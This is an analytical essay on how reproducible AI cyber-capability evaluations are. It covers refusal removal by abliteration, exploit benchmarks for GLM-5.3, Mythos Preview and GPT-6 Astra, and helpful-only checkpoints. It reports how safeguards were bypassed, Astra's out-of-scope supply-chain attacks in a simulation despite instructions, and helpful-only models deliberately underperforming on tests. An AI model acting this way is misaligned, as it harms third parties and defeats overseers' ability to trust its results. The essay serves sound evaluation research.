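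The usual measure of side effects is the divergence between the original and altered models' first-token probabilities on harmless prompts. It does not reliably separate damaging edits from harmless ones. In Young's tests with the searching tool, the divergence was 0.248 for Yi and 0.317 for Mistral 7B, yet Yi lost 18.8 points in mathematics and Mistral lost 0.2. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* also reports that limiting first-token divergence did not bound the loss of capability.

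Size is the hardest explanation to test because, among the experiments in the table, those on abliterated models above 72 billion parameters measured capability only with MMLU, and those on mathematics and reasoning used models no larger than 20 billion. Among the 24 models that Hadetskyi and colleagues altered, a very large one, DeepSeek-V3, had the largest MMLU loss, but the still larger Kimi K2 lost almost nothing. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning model that Halloran abliterated lost more than either, 4.4 points. Among the fine-tuned Llama 3 models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested, answer quality dropped less in the larger models. These results give little evidence that size alone makes a model more fragile, but they don't rule it out for the tasks that matter most.

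The claim about frontier models may still be right for another reason, since most of them are now reasoning models, and in Halloran's pairs reasoning models lost more than other models of the same size. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were originally ordinary chat models, so their stable MMLU scores may be a poor guide to today's systems. Until someone compares a large reasoning model with its altered copy on difficult multi-step tasks, a tester who alters one should expect some loss and measure it.

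### Small losses over many steps

A loss too small to notice on a short benchmark can matter a great deal in a long attack. Suppose an attack has n steps, the model must complete all of them, and it succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the attack is then

P = pⁿ

A model with 99% reliability per step completes a 32-step attack 72% of the time. Lowering per-step reliability to 98% reduces this to 52%, which is more than a quarter fewer successes.

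A short benchmark would probably miss this difference. Distinguishing 99% from 98% requires about 2,300 separate tasks per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Isaac and Gervais had 30 security tasks. In the long attack, the same loss grows to 20 percentage points, which about 90 runs per checkpoint would be enough to detect, though ten runs, a common number for expensive simulations, would still be too few.

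The formula exaggerates the effect if the model can notice its mistakes and try again. With one retry at each failed step, and the same chance of success, 99% reliability becomes 99.99% and 98% becomes 99.96%. The chances of completing all 32 steps are then 99.7% and 98.7%, so the difference almost disappears. Real attacks fall between these two cases, because some mistakes are easy to reverse and others lock the attacker out or go unnoticed. Refusal removal might also damage the ability to recover, for instance by making a model more likely to get stuck in a loop. A benchmark of single replies does not measure that ability, so measuring how much an altered model has lost requires long tasks.

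### When the stock checkpoint is enough

A tester can avoid damaging the model if the stock checkpoint attempts the tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes tests of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute found its evaluations "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly in reverse engineering, where the task is to work out how a program functions without its source code. AISI got past these refusals by repeating the tasks a few times.

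Repeating a refused task works when the refusal is partly a matter of chance. If a model refuses a task one time in five, the probability that it refuses three times in a row is below 1%. Repetition also leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't damage the model. It cannot help with a task that the model refuses every time. Testers should publish the number of repeats they allowed with the score, because someone who runs each task once could get a lower score from the same checkpoint.

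The first set of tests had 70 tasks, each covering a specific skill such as finding a vulnerability or breaking weak cryptography. AISI gave every model five attempts per task, with its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

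The longer test was the 32-step "The Last Ones", with ten runs per model and the usual limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while V4-Pro did not get as far as the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the runs whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long plan.

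That ambiguity would be worse with an altered model, because damage from the alteration would be another possible cause. Running both the stock and altered checkpoints would help to separate that cause from the others. AISI estimates that one full-length run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so 90 runs of each version would cost roughly $8,300 if the altered copy cost the same to run. Most organisations that publish such evaluations can afford this, and the comparison is practical whenever the stock checkpoint attempts the attack as readily as GLM-5.2 did.

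## The GLM-5.3 evaluations of September 2026

Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 mixes results from the stock checkpoint with results from a copy its researchers had altered. Z.ai launched the model on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later. CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking skill on 17 September, and Anthropic published its study on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview can, and that Z.ai released it "without meaningful safeguards". CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber work, but placed it about four months behind the best US models. On the one benchmark both organisations used, CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 is five times Anthropic's.

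### Which weights produced which result

Anthropic's researchers made the altered checkpoint by abliterating GLM-5.3. According to Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), this took about 2,200 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) and cost roughly $4,400. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* reports that the researchers had no experience with the technique. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours and $1,200.

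The stock checkpoint refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Reports of the rate after abliteration differ. Vonk gives 2 to 12%, and DonanımHaber gives 3%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6%, and 14% for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. The GLM-5.3 figures are compatible if Anthropic used several sets of requests. The range would then cover all the sets, and 3% and 6% would each be an average or the result on one set.

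Someone who rebuilds the altered checkpoint needs the refusal rate for each set of requests, because the overall range doesn't show how closely the copy matches. A copy that refuses 10% of a set is close to Anthropic's checkpoint if that checkpoint refused 12% of the set, but a poor match if it refused 2%.

The post's headline figure for safeguards also combines results from two checkpoints. Fasano and colleagues write that attackers can bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Vonk breaks this range down into three methods, each tested in 50 trials. Two methods used the stock checkpoint and worked in 64% and 92% of trials. The third, abliteration, alters the weights and worked in every trial.

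Finding no refusals in 50 trials, or 100% compliance, does not rule out occasional refusals. A model that refused 6% of the time would still show no refusals in about one of every 22 sets of 50 independent trials. The simulated tests also differ from direct requests for harmful help, so the altered model could comply every time in the tests and still occasionally refuse direct requests.

Fasano and colleagues add that the attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. According to Vonk, Anthropic could try only one of the three methods on Claude as customers use it, because the company's interface blocks another and abliteration requires weights that customers do not have. The comparison is good evidence that closed access prevents some attacks, but much weaker evidence that Claude's weights would keep refusing if an attacker had them.

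Vonk reports no drop on science questions after abliteration, and Kumari writes that the altered model could still perform most of its normal tasks. Neither result shows whether the model remained as good at hacking.

It is less clear which checkpoint produced the exploit scores used in the comparison with Mythos Preview. Vonk, Kumari and Tom's Hardware all label them only as GLM-5.3. The stock checkpoint seems more likely, since Irregular later found that it refused none of 13 attack scenarios. If the scores came from the stock checkpoint, abliteration did not affect the comparison, and anyone with enough hardware can test the same weights. If they came from the altered checkpoint, any damage from abliteration would have lowered them, and an exact re-run would require Anthropic's copy.

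Vonk does not mention a release of that copy or the transcripts of its runs. Other people put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of the model's release, but these are different checkpoints, so testing them could not confirm Anthropic's exact figures.

### The exploit tests

Anthropic's largest test used a benchmark that Z.ai and CAISI had also run. *ExploitBench* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known bug into an exploit, a program that uses the bug to take control of the affected software. It has 41 bugs, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. All of them were reported in 2024 or later and have already been fixed, so the model doesn't have to find the bugs, but it does have to defeat V8's other defences, which remain active. For each bug, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit, which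 gives some idea of the difficulty.

The benchmark divides a full exploit into 16 stages and measures each separately, so a tester can see how far a failed attempt got. It limits attempts by the number of turns, or exchanges between the model and the test environment, because a time limit would penalise a model whose provider happened to respond slowly.

Anthropic counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 produced 50 in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56.

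The second test, Binary Exploitation, is internal to Anthropic. Its tasks use open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically searches software for bugs. To succeed, the model must achieve a full control-flow hijack, meaning it can choose what instructions the program executes next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly selected tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

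Success counts of 4 and 6 are too small to rank GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. If each model tried each task once, two equally able models would differ by at least this much about three times in four (Fisher's exact test). Even 4 successes against none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The case for a threshold is stronger across several models, since Tom's Hardware reports that two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also scored zero.

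Anthropic's researchers also used the models in longer sessions. In one, a researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown bugs in the JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another, GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from known Chrome bugs in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

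The sessions show that the models can do such things at least once with a skilled person's help. They do not give a success rate, because that would require knowing how many similar sessions failed. The sessions are also hard to repeat, because the result depends on what the researcher directed the model towards and when the researcher intervened.

### How much a gap of six exploits means

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt is independent of the others, the standard error of the gap is

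SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is 410. This gives 2.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±4.6 points around the gap, so the result is compatible with anything from GLM-5.3 being 3.1 points ahead to Mythos Preview being 6.1 points ahead. The test therefore does not establish that Mythos Preview is better, but it does not establish that the two are equal either. A lead of 6.1 points would mean that Mythos Preview succeeds half again as often as GLM-5.3.

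But the attempts are not independent. If Anthropic used all 41 bugs and divided the 410 attempts evenly, each bug got ten attempts. A model that has solved a bug once is much more likely to solve it again than to solve a randomly chosen bug, so ten attempts at one bug provide less information about V8 bugs in general than one attempt at each of ten bugs.

Suppose GLM-5.3 solves five bugs on all ten attempts and never solves the others, for a total of 50. Mythos Preview solves the same five every time and a sixth bug six times in ten, for a total of 56. To estimate how the gap might differ on other V8 bugs, one can take the difference between the models' success rates on each bug and measure how much these 41 differences vary:

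SE = s / √41

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. The models differ on only one bug, so the interval is about ±2.9 points, narrower than the original calculation.

Now suppose Mythos Preview solves five different bugs every time, plus a sixth bug six times in ten. The totals are still 50 and 56, but the models now differ on 11 bugs, and the interval grows to about ±15.6 points. With such a small benchmark, the choice of bugs could easily determine which model scored higher.

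If the test is re-run on the same 41 bugs, the interval is about ±0.7 points in both examples, because every result except the one on the sixth bug is certain. Someone who re-ran it and got a gap of five points would have good reason to suspect a difference in the checkpoint or settings, although a gap that size would be unremarkable on a new set of bugs.

Real results are probably less extreme than either example, with some bugs solved on only a few attempts. Readers could calculate the right interval from the number of successes on each bug, but not from the totals, which do not show how the successes were spread across bugs.

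### CAISI's scores and the four-month lag

According to Vonk, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 61.1% on ExploitBench, against 100% for the best US model. On another benchmark, ExploitGym, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%. Z.ai had published an ExploitBench score of its own, which eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives as 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. So GLM-5.3 has at least three scores on one benchmark:

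| Tester | What counts towards the score | GLM-5.3's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits, over all attempts | 12.2% |
| Z.ai | All stages reached on a bug in any of three passes | 54.4% |
| CAISI | The best of three attempts at each bug, with partial credit | 61.1% |

Taking the best of several attempts explains some of the difference. If GLM-5.3 completes an exploit in 12.2% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is at most 1 − (1 − 0.122)³, or about 32%. It would reach 32% only if all the bugs were equally hard for it. If it always solved a few bugs and never solved the rest, its chance would stay at 12.2%.

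The remaining 29 or more points must come from partial credit or differences in elicitation. Partial credit could easily account for them. If all 16 stages counted equally, a model that completed 10 stages on every bug but never finished an exploit would score 62.5% under CAISI's rule and zero under Anthropic's.

Z.ai's and CAISI's scores are closer because their scoring rules are similar, but the rules do not explain the remaining gap. Z.ai combined the stages reached in different passes, while CAISI took the best single pass. On the same runs, Z.ai's rule would give a score at least as high as CAISI's, yet Z.ai's score is 6.7 points lower. Chance or differences in elicitation could explain this. Z.ai ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, with up to 300 turns per attempt, and CAISI may have used a different setup.

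CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag comes from a measure that combines several tests. CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2 includes an appendix on item response theory, a method from educational testing, and the agency probably used the same approach for GLM-5.3. In its simplest form, the method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and estimates the chance of success as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

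A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. The tester chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which puts models on a common scale even if they did not all take the same tests. The lag is roughly the time since a US model first reached GLM-5.3's ability.

This also makes the lag CAISI reported easier to reconcile with Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*), and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 four months and one week later. If Mythos Preview was at the US frontier in April, a model that matched it in August would be about four months behind. CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the stronger models that US developers had by then.

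The agreement is only approximate. Counting from the release of GLM-5.3's weights instead of its launch adds two weeks to the lag. A combined measure can also hide differences between skills, so GLM-5.3 could be close to Mythos Preview at building exploits and further behind at other cyber tasks, or the reverse. AISI recorded higher scores for a later Mythos Preview checkpoint than for an earlier one, so "comparable to Mythos Preview" may be a stronger claim if it refers to the later checkpoint.

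Both CAISI and Anthropic tested the US models with their safeguards off. CAISI explained in its evaluation of Kimi K3 that it does this to reduce refusals and measure a model's maximum capability. This is the right way to judge how far Chinese developers have progressed, but comparing an altered GLM-5.3 with a US model that has its safeguards on is more relevant to what criminals can use. GLM-5.3 may well perform better in that comparison.

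### Commercial interests and later tests

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because evidence that open weights are dangerous helps a company that sells access to closed models. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic is considering a stock-market listing. Vonk points out that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor and that Anthropic's post ends by asking governments to test its successors. However, Anthropic also had to admit that a model anyone can download came close to one it had considered too dangerous to release.

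Z.ai emphasised GLM-5.3's hacking skill before Anthropic did, and had its own reasons to do so. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai had trained the model on practice cyber tasks and claimed a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, which was higher than the score of Anthropic's Fable 5. Since the two competitors agree that the model is highly capable, Anthropic is unlikely to have invented that finding.

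The companies disagree more about the safeguards. Z.ai says it spent two weeks strengthening them, while Anthropic says the model has no meaningful ones. Since the stock checkpoint refuses most direct requests for harm, Anthropic's claim is best read as a judgement about how easily users can get past the refusals. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control modifications once the weights were public. The Straits Times reports in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that Z.ai did not immediately respond when asked about Irregular's later findings.

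In October, Irregular published the most detailed results of any later test. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical. Irregular's findings support CAISI's view that GLM-5.3 leads open-weight models and trails the best US ones, but they cannot establish whether it matches Mythos Preview.

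Irregular also found a problem that could affect other tests of GLM-5.3. It planted bugs in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Help Net Security reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can find a planted bug by comparing the two versions, which takes less skill than finding an unfamiliar bug. In some runs, the memorised code only supported a finding the model had already made, so the share of successes that depended on it is lower.

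In a separate test, Irregular prohibited the model from reproducing memorised code, but it repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, since the code is already in the model's weights. The same could happen on ExploitBench, because V8 is open source and its bugs have public fixes. Irregular saw similar behaviour in closed models, so memorisation could also inflate Mythos Preview's score. The effect on the gap between the two models' scores is unknown.

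Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. It found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with Anthropic's finding of a large improvement over GLM-5.2, but because the result compares only two Z.ai models, it cannot confirm how GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos Preview.

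### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can check some of the claims much more fully than others. The table below treats Anthropic's exploit scores for GLM-5.3 as results from the stock checkpoint.

| Claim | Exact re-run | Rebuild | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 completed 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts | Possible with the public weights and Anthropic's exact settings | Not needed | Z.ai and CAISI ran the benchmark with different scoring rules |
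| Mythos Preview completed 56 of 410 | Only with Anthropic's cooperation | Impossible without the weights | AISI tested Mythos Preview on other cyber tasks |
| GLM-5.3 scored 4% on Binary Exploitation | Only with Anthropic's internal tasks | Not needed | Possible with other bugs in open-source software |
| Abliteration cut refusals from over 90% to 2–12% | Only with Anthropic's altered weights and the same requests | Possible for perhaps $1,200–$4,400, but the copy may differ | Possible with other altered copies |
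| Abliteration caused no drop on science questions | Only with Anthropic's altered weights and the same questions | Possible at the same cost, with the same limitation | Possible with other altered copies or questions |
| GLM-5.3 built a browser attack in a day-long session | Not realistic, since the result depended on one researcher's choices | Not needed | Possible with other researchers and software |
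| GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the best US models | Only with CAISI's full set of tests and US models without safeguards | Not needed | Irregular also found that it trails leading US models, but did not measure the lag in months |
| GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios | Only with Irregular's scenarios and settings | Not needed | Possible with other multi-stage attack simulations |

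## Tests on closed developers' unreleased checkpoints

Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic often cannot use the model version that produced the published results on dangerous capabilities. The developer, or a partner such as AISI, may have tested different weights, the same weights with fewer safeguards, or both.

### The versions behind the figures

A helpful-only model gets different post-training from the product, so it can differ in skill and manner as well as in how often it refuses. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI removed safety-related questions and refusals from the post-training data, then used a reward model (a second model that scores answers) to train this version to answer every query.

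Developers also save snapshots during training, and testers may get one because the final model does not exist yet. An early snapshot is usually less capable than the final model, but it can also behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains why the company is retiring a biology test in which the model must pick out the proteins that bind to a target. The test was supposed to hide how many correct answers each question had, but some interim checkpoints inferred the number from a variable name in the test software. A snapshot that uses such a clue could outscore a more capable later version.

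A pre-release candidate is closer to the product. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days evaluating what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. The remaining differences are probably small, but outsiders have to take the developer's word for that.

Some testers use the stock weights with the classifiers switched off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes three layers of protection: refusals trained into the weights, classifiers around the model, and later detection of abuse. Switching off the classifiers leaves the trained refusals in place. Those refusals can also vary by user, because OpenAI trained Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of requests from people flagged as potentially high-risk. Two accounts could therefore get different refusal rates from identical weights.

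Developers also offer some security professionals a variant with looser cyber restrictions. It may be unclear from the name whether the variant has different weights or only different safeguards. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* labels one curve in AISI's chart for the simulation "The Last Ones" as GPT-5.5-Cyber, while AISI attributes its result to GPT-5.5. If AISI used the less restricted variant, a customer with ordinary GPT-5.5 might get refusals that AISI did not.

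### Kimi K3 against US models without safeguards

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On ExploitBench, the leading US models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, the most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17 and completed the attack in one of ten runs.

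The two agencies disabled the US models' system-level safeguards, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Safeguards therefore did little to restrict either the US models or Kimi K3 during the tests.

The ranking could easily reverse for customers, who get the US models with those safeguards on. If blocked tasks score zero and the US models do as well as before on the rest, their average falls below Kimi K3's once the safeguards block more than 1 − 32.2/76.2, or about 58%, of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 91% of its Cybench runs in the test by Kassianik and colleagues, so a block rate above 58% on exploit development is quite plausible.

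The size of the gap also depends on whether the score includes partial credit. The US models achieved arbitrary code execution, the top stage of the benchmark, on an average of 20 of the 41 bugs, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Counting only complete exploits would give the US models about 49% and Kimi K3 0%.

An outsider can repeat only the Kimi half of the comparison, and perhaps not exactly. The agencies published their first results on 23 July and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, so the agencies probably tested a hosted copy. They write that the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests. Someone who downloads the weights has to assume that the weights match the hosted model and that the hosting software did not affect its performance. To repeat the US half, an outsider would need the same models with the safeguards off.

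The agencies also placed Kimi K3 on a combined scale inspired by item response theory. They based its position on ExploitBench alone, which covers one kind of hacking in one piece of software, while the other models' positions came from a wider range of tasks. The estimate for Kimi K3 therefore has a larger margin of error and could change a lot once testers include other skills.

The Decoder suggests that safeguards may have helped create the gap. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so outputs collected through the public interface would contain little exploit work. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a decision by Moonshot to spend little effort on hacking, so they don't show whether the accusation is true.

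### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The two Mythos Preview checkpoints are the clearest case of different test results under one product name. The newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the older one, and was the only one to complete "Cooling Tower". AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with later iterations of a model, even when the developer has not released a new model.

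Average progress is more informative than the number of completions, because a run that stops at step 30 counts for more than one that stops at step 5. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. On "Cooling Tower", the April checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections. That failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment, so the later success doesn't necessarily mean that this ability improved.

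Epoch AI could not include the newer checkpoint's "Cooling Tower" completions in its cyber index because the index uses average progress, and AISI had published only the number of complete runs. The index therefore left out one of the results that most clearly separated the two checkpoints.

Other benchmark scores for Mythos Preview came from the early checkpoint, including its score on Microsoft's CTI-REALM, a test of defensive skill. For ExploitBench, Epoch AI could download complete runs for the other models, but it found only an average for each bug for the April version of Mythos Preview. Outsiders therefore could not check how Mythos Preview got its score, as they could for the other models.

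Small differences between reports can also reverse a ranking. In its April post, AISI gave Mythos Preview a success rate of 73% on expert-level hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a later AISI comparison in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. GPT-5.5's score is higher than Mythos Preview's later score but lower than its April score. AISI may have changed the tasks or the checkpoint, or the later figure may come from new runs.

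GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts in one AISI post and 3 of 10 in a later one. One extra success could easily be chance, so it does not show that the checkpoint changed. Only AISI or the developer can say whether the weights were different.

### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested Astra before its public release, with its cyber classifiers off. The most widely reported result was about Astra's behaviour more than its skill. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models generated the responses to Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system. AISI counted how often Astra attacked targets outside the exercise by tampering with software that other people install (a supply-chain attack).

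Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs included a completed attack of this kind. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. OpenAI gives different numbers from AISI's tests. Astra made out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out.

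The reason for the difference between 29.2% and 12% is unclear. AISI may have used different instructions, a different set of challenges or another pre-release checkpoint. Changing only the wording of the instructions cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%, so someone who had the exact checkpoint but paraphrased the prompt could get a very different result.

Switching off the classifiers brings a capability score closer to the model's maximum, but in this test of behaviour it shows how the model tends to act without them. It doesn't show how often a customer would see a completed attack, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this activity. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, the rate in the test overstates the danger elsewhere. AISI still thinks it is possible that the model would attempt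 such attacks outside a simulation.

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20, so a perfect record doesn't prove perfect reliability. But the difference from Sol is much too large to explain by luck or by a minor change between a candidate and the released model.

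Customers would have trouble reproducing this result. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the tested models lacked the public versions' protections against cyberattacks. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the product has stricter safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra had been generally available for two weeks when AISI published, so many readers would reasonably have assumed the results described the model they could buy.

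Two settings affect how later results can be compared with these. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI plans to correct it in future versions of the network, so a later model that does worse there may have faced a harder task. AISI also ran these tests without internet access. In an evaluation that began on 25 July, it had left live internet access on and disabled Sol's classifiers. OpenAI says AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of that test, two of them involving Sol. Internet access can let a model download tools, so the setting may affect the score as well as the risk.

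The main obstacle to repeating Zero Energy is that outsiders lack the simulated network and a version of the model that will attack it. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, so 12 runs would cost about $2,000.

### What the public interface gives instead

Running the same tests through a public account measures the model's safeguards as well as its capability. SaferAI, a non-profit, reported in August 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that it could not complete the CyberGym benchmark. Such a result indicates what an ordinary user can get from the product, but it can neither confirm nor refute a score the developer obtained with the safeguards off.

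Adjusting for refusals afterwards is a poor substitute for running a version that does not refuse. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%. If OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers, which leaves three ways to report the same responses:

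| Treatment of the 16 unanswered questions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38 / 60 | 63.3% |
| Leave them out | 38 / 44 | 86.4% |
| Count them as correct | 54 / 60 | 90.0% |

OpenAI compares the score with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra falls below it under one rule and above it under the other two, and OpenAI uses the highest figure as a cautious upper bound. SecureBio, which tested Astra before release, leaves refused questions out of its knowledge scores, although the refused questions may be harder than the rest.

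None of these rules can recover the answers the model did not give. The problem is worse on a public account, because a classifier may also stop a long task partway through, and the tester then cannot know whether the model would have finished. This is the practical reason to use helpful-only models, provided they have the same skills as the product.

### Whether a helpful-only model is a faithful stand-in

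OpenAI published scores for both Astra and a helpful-only version on four biology tests, so readers can compare the two directly. In these tests, a model must predict the results of laboratory experiments.

| What the model predicts | Direction of scale | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations change a human protein's function | Higher is better | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| How well coronaviruses enter cells | Higher is better | 0.42 | 0.45 |
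| How a virus of bacteria and its host's DNA evolve | Lower is better | 13.13 | 12.58 |
| Which proteins bind to a target | Higher is better | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The helpful-only version did slightly better than the other version on two tests and slightly worse on one, and both did equally badly on the fourth. There is no sign of a general loss of skill. Neither version reached OpenAI's warning threshold on any of the four tests, so the choice of checkpoint did not change the conclusion. However, four tests of biological prediction are weak evidence of how the two versions would compare on long hacking tasks.

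For the protein-function test, OpenAI's results table gives the higher of the two checkpoints' scores. This is sensible for a cautious estimate of risk, since either checkpoint might show more of the underlying skill. But if a developer applies this rule to every test, one column of results can contain scores from both checkpoints, and someone who re-runs the tests on either one alone will reproduce only some of those scores.

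Helpful-only training can also change behaviour in unintended ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o gave harmful answers on 7% of an evaluation meant to detect misaligned behaviour. These answers were confined to a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the researchers found no general tendency to misbehave. When they trained the helpful-only model and the ordinary one on incorrect answers, both became misaligned to a similar degree, so the helpful-only version was a fair substitute in that experiment.

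Researchers later tested helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and found more problems. The Sonnet 4 version sometimes expressed a wish for fewer restrictions and offered unorthodox political views more readily than the original. Most of the helpful-only models they tested supported users' delusions, as if training had taught them not to question anything.

Two of their findings bear on capability scores. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, so a low score could still understate its ability. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 was more likely than the ordinary version to underperform on purpose. To test this, the researchers gave the model a goal, let it discover that a high arithmetic score would interfere with that goal, and then gave it arithmetic problems. The ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise,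 while the helpful-only version tended to put the goal first. Most capability evaluations contain no such conflict, so the effect on an ordinary hacking score may be small.

The researchers also trained their own helpful-only models from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Simple training on examples of compliance produced many of the same faults. Training on a similar amount of harmless data did not produce serious misalignment, so the examples of compliance were probably responsible. Adding examples that taught the model a consistent character reduced most of the faults. However, the versions also trained on synthetic documents describing this character deliberately underperformed more often, occasionally even without being given a goal. Repairing a helpful-only model's behaviour could therefore make its capability scores less trustworthy.

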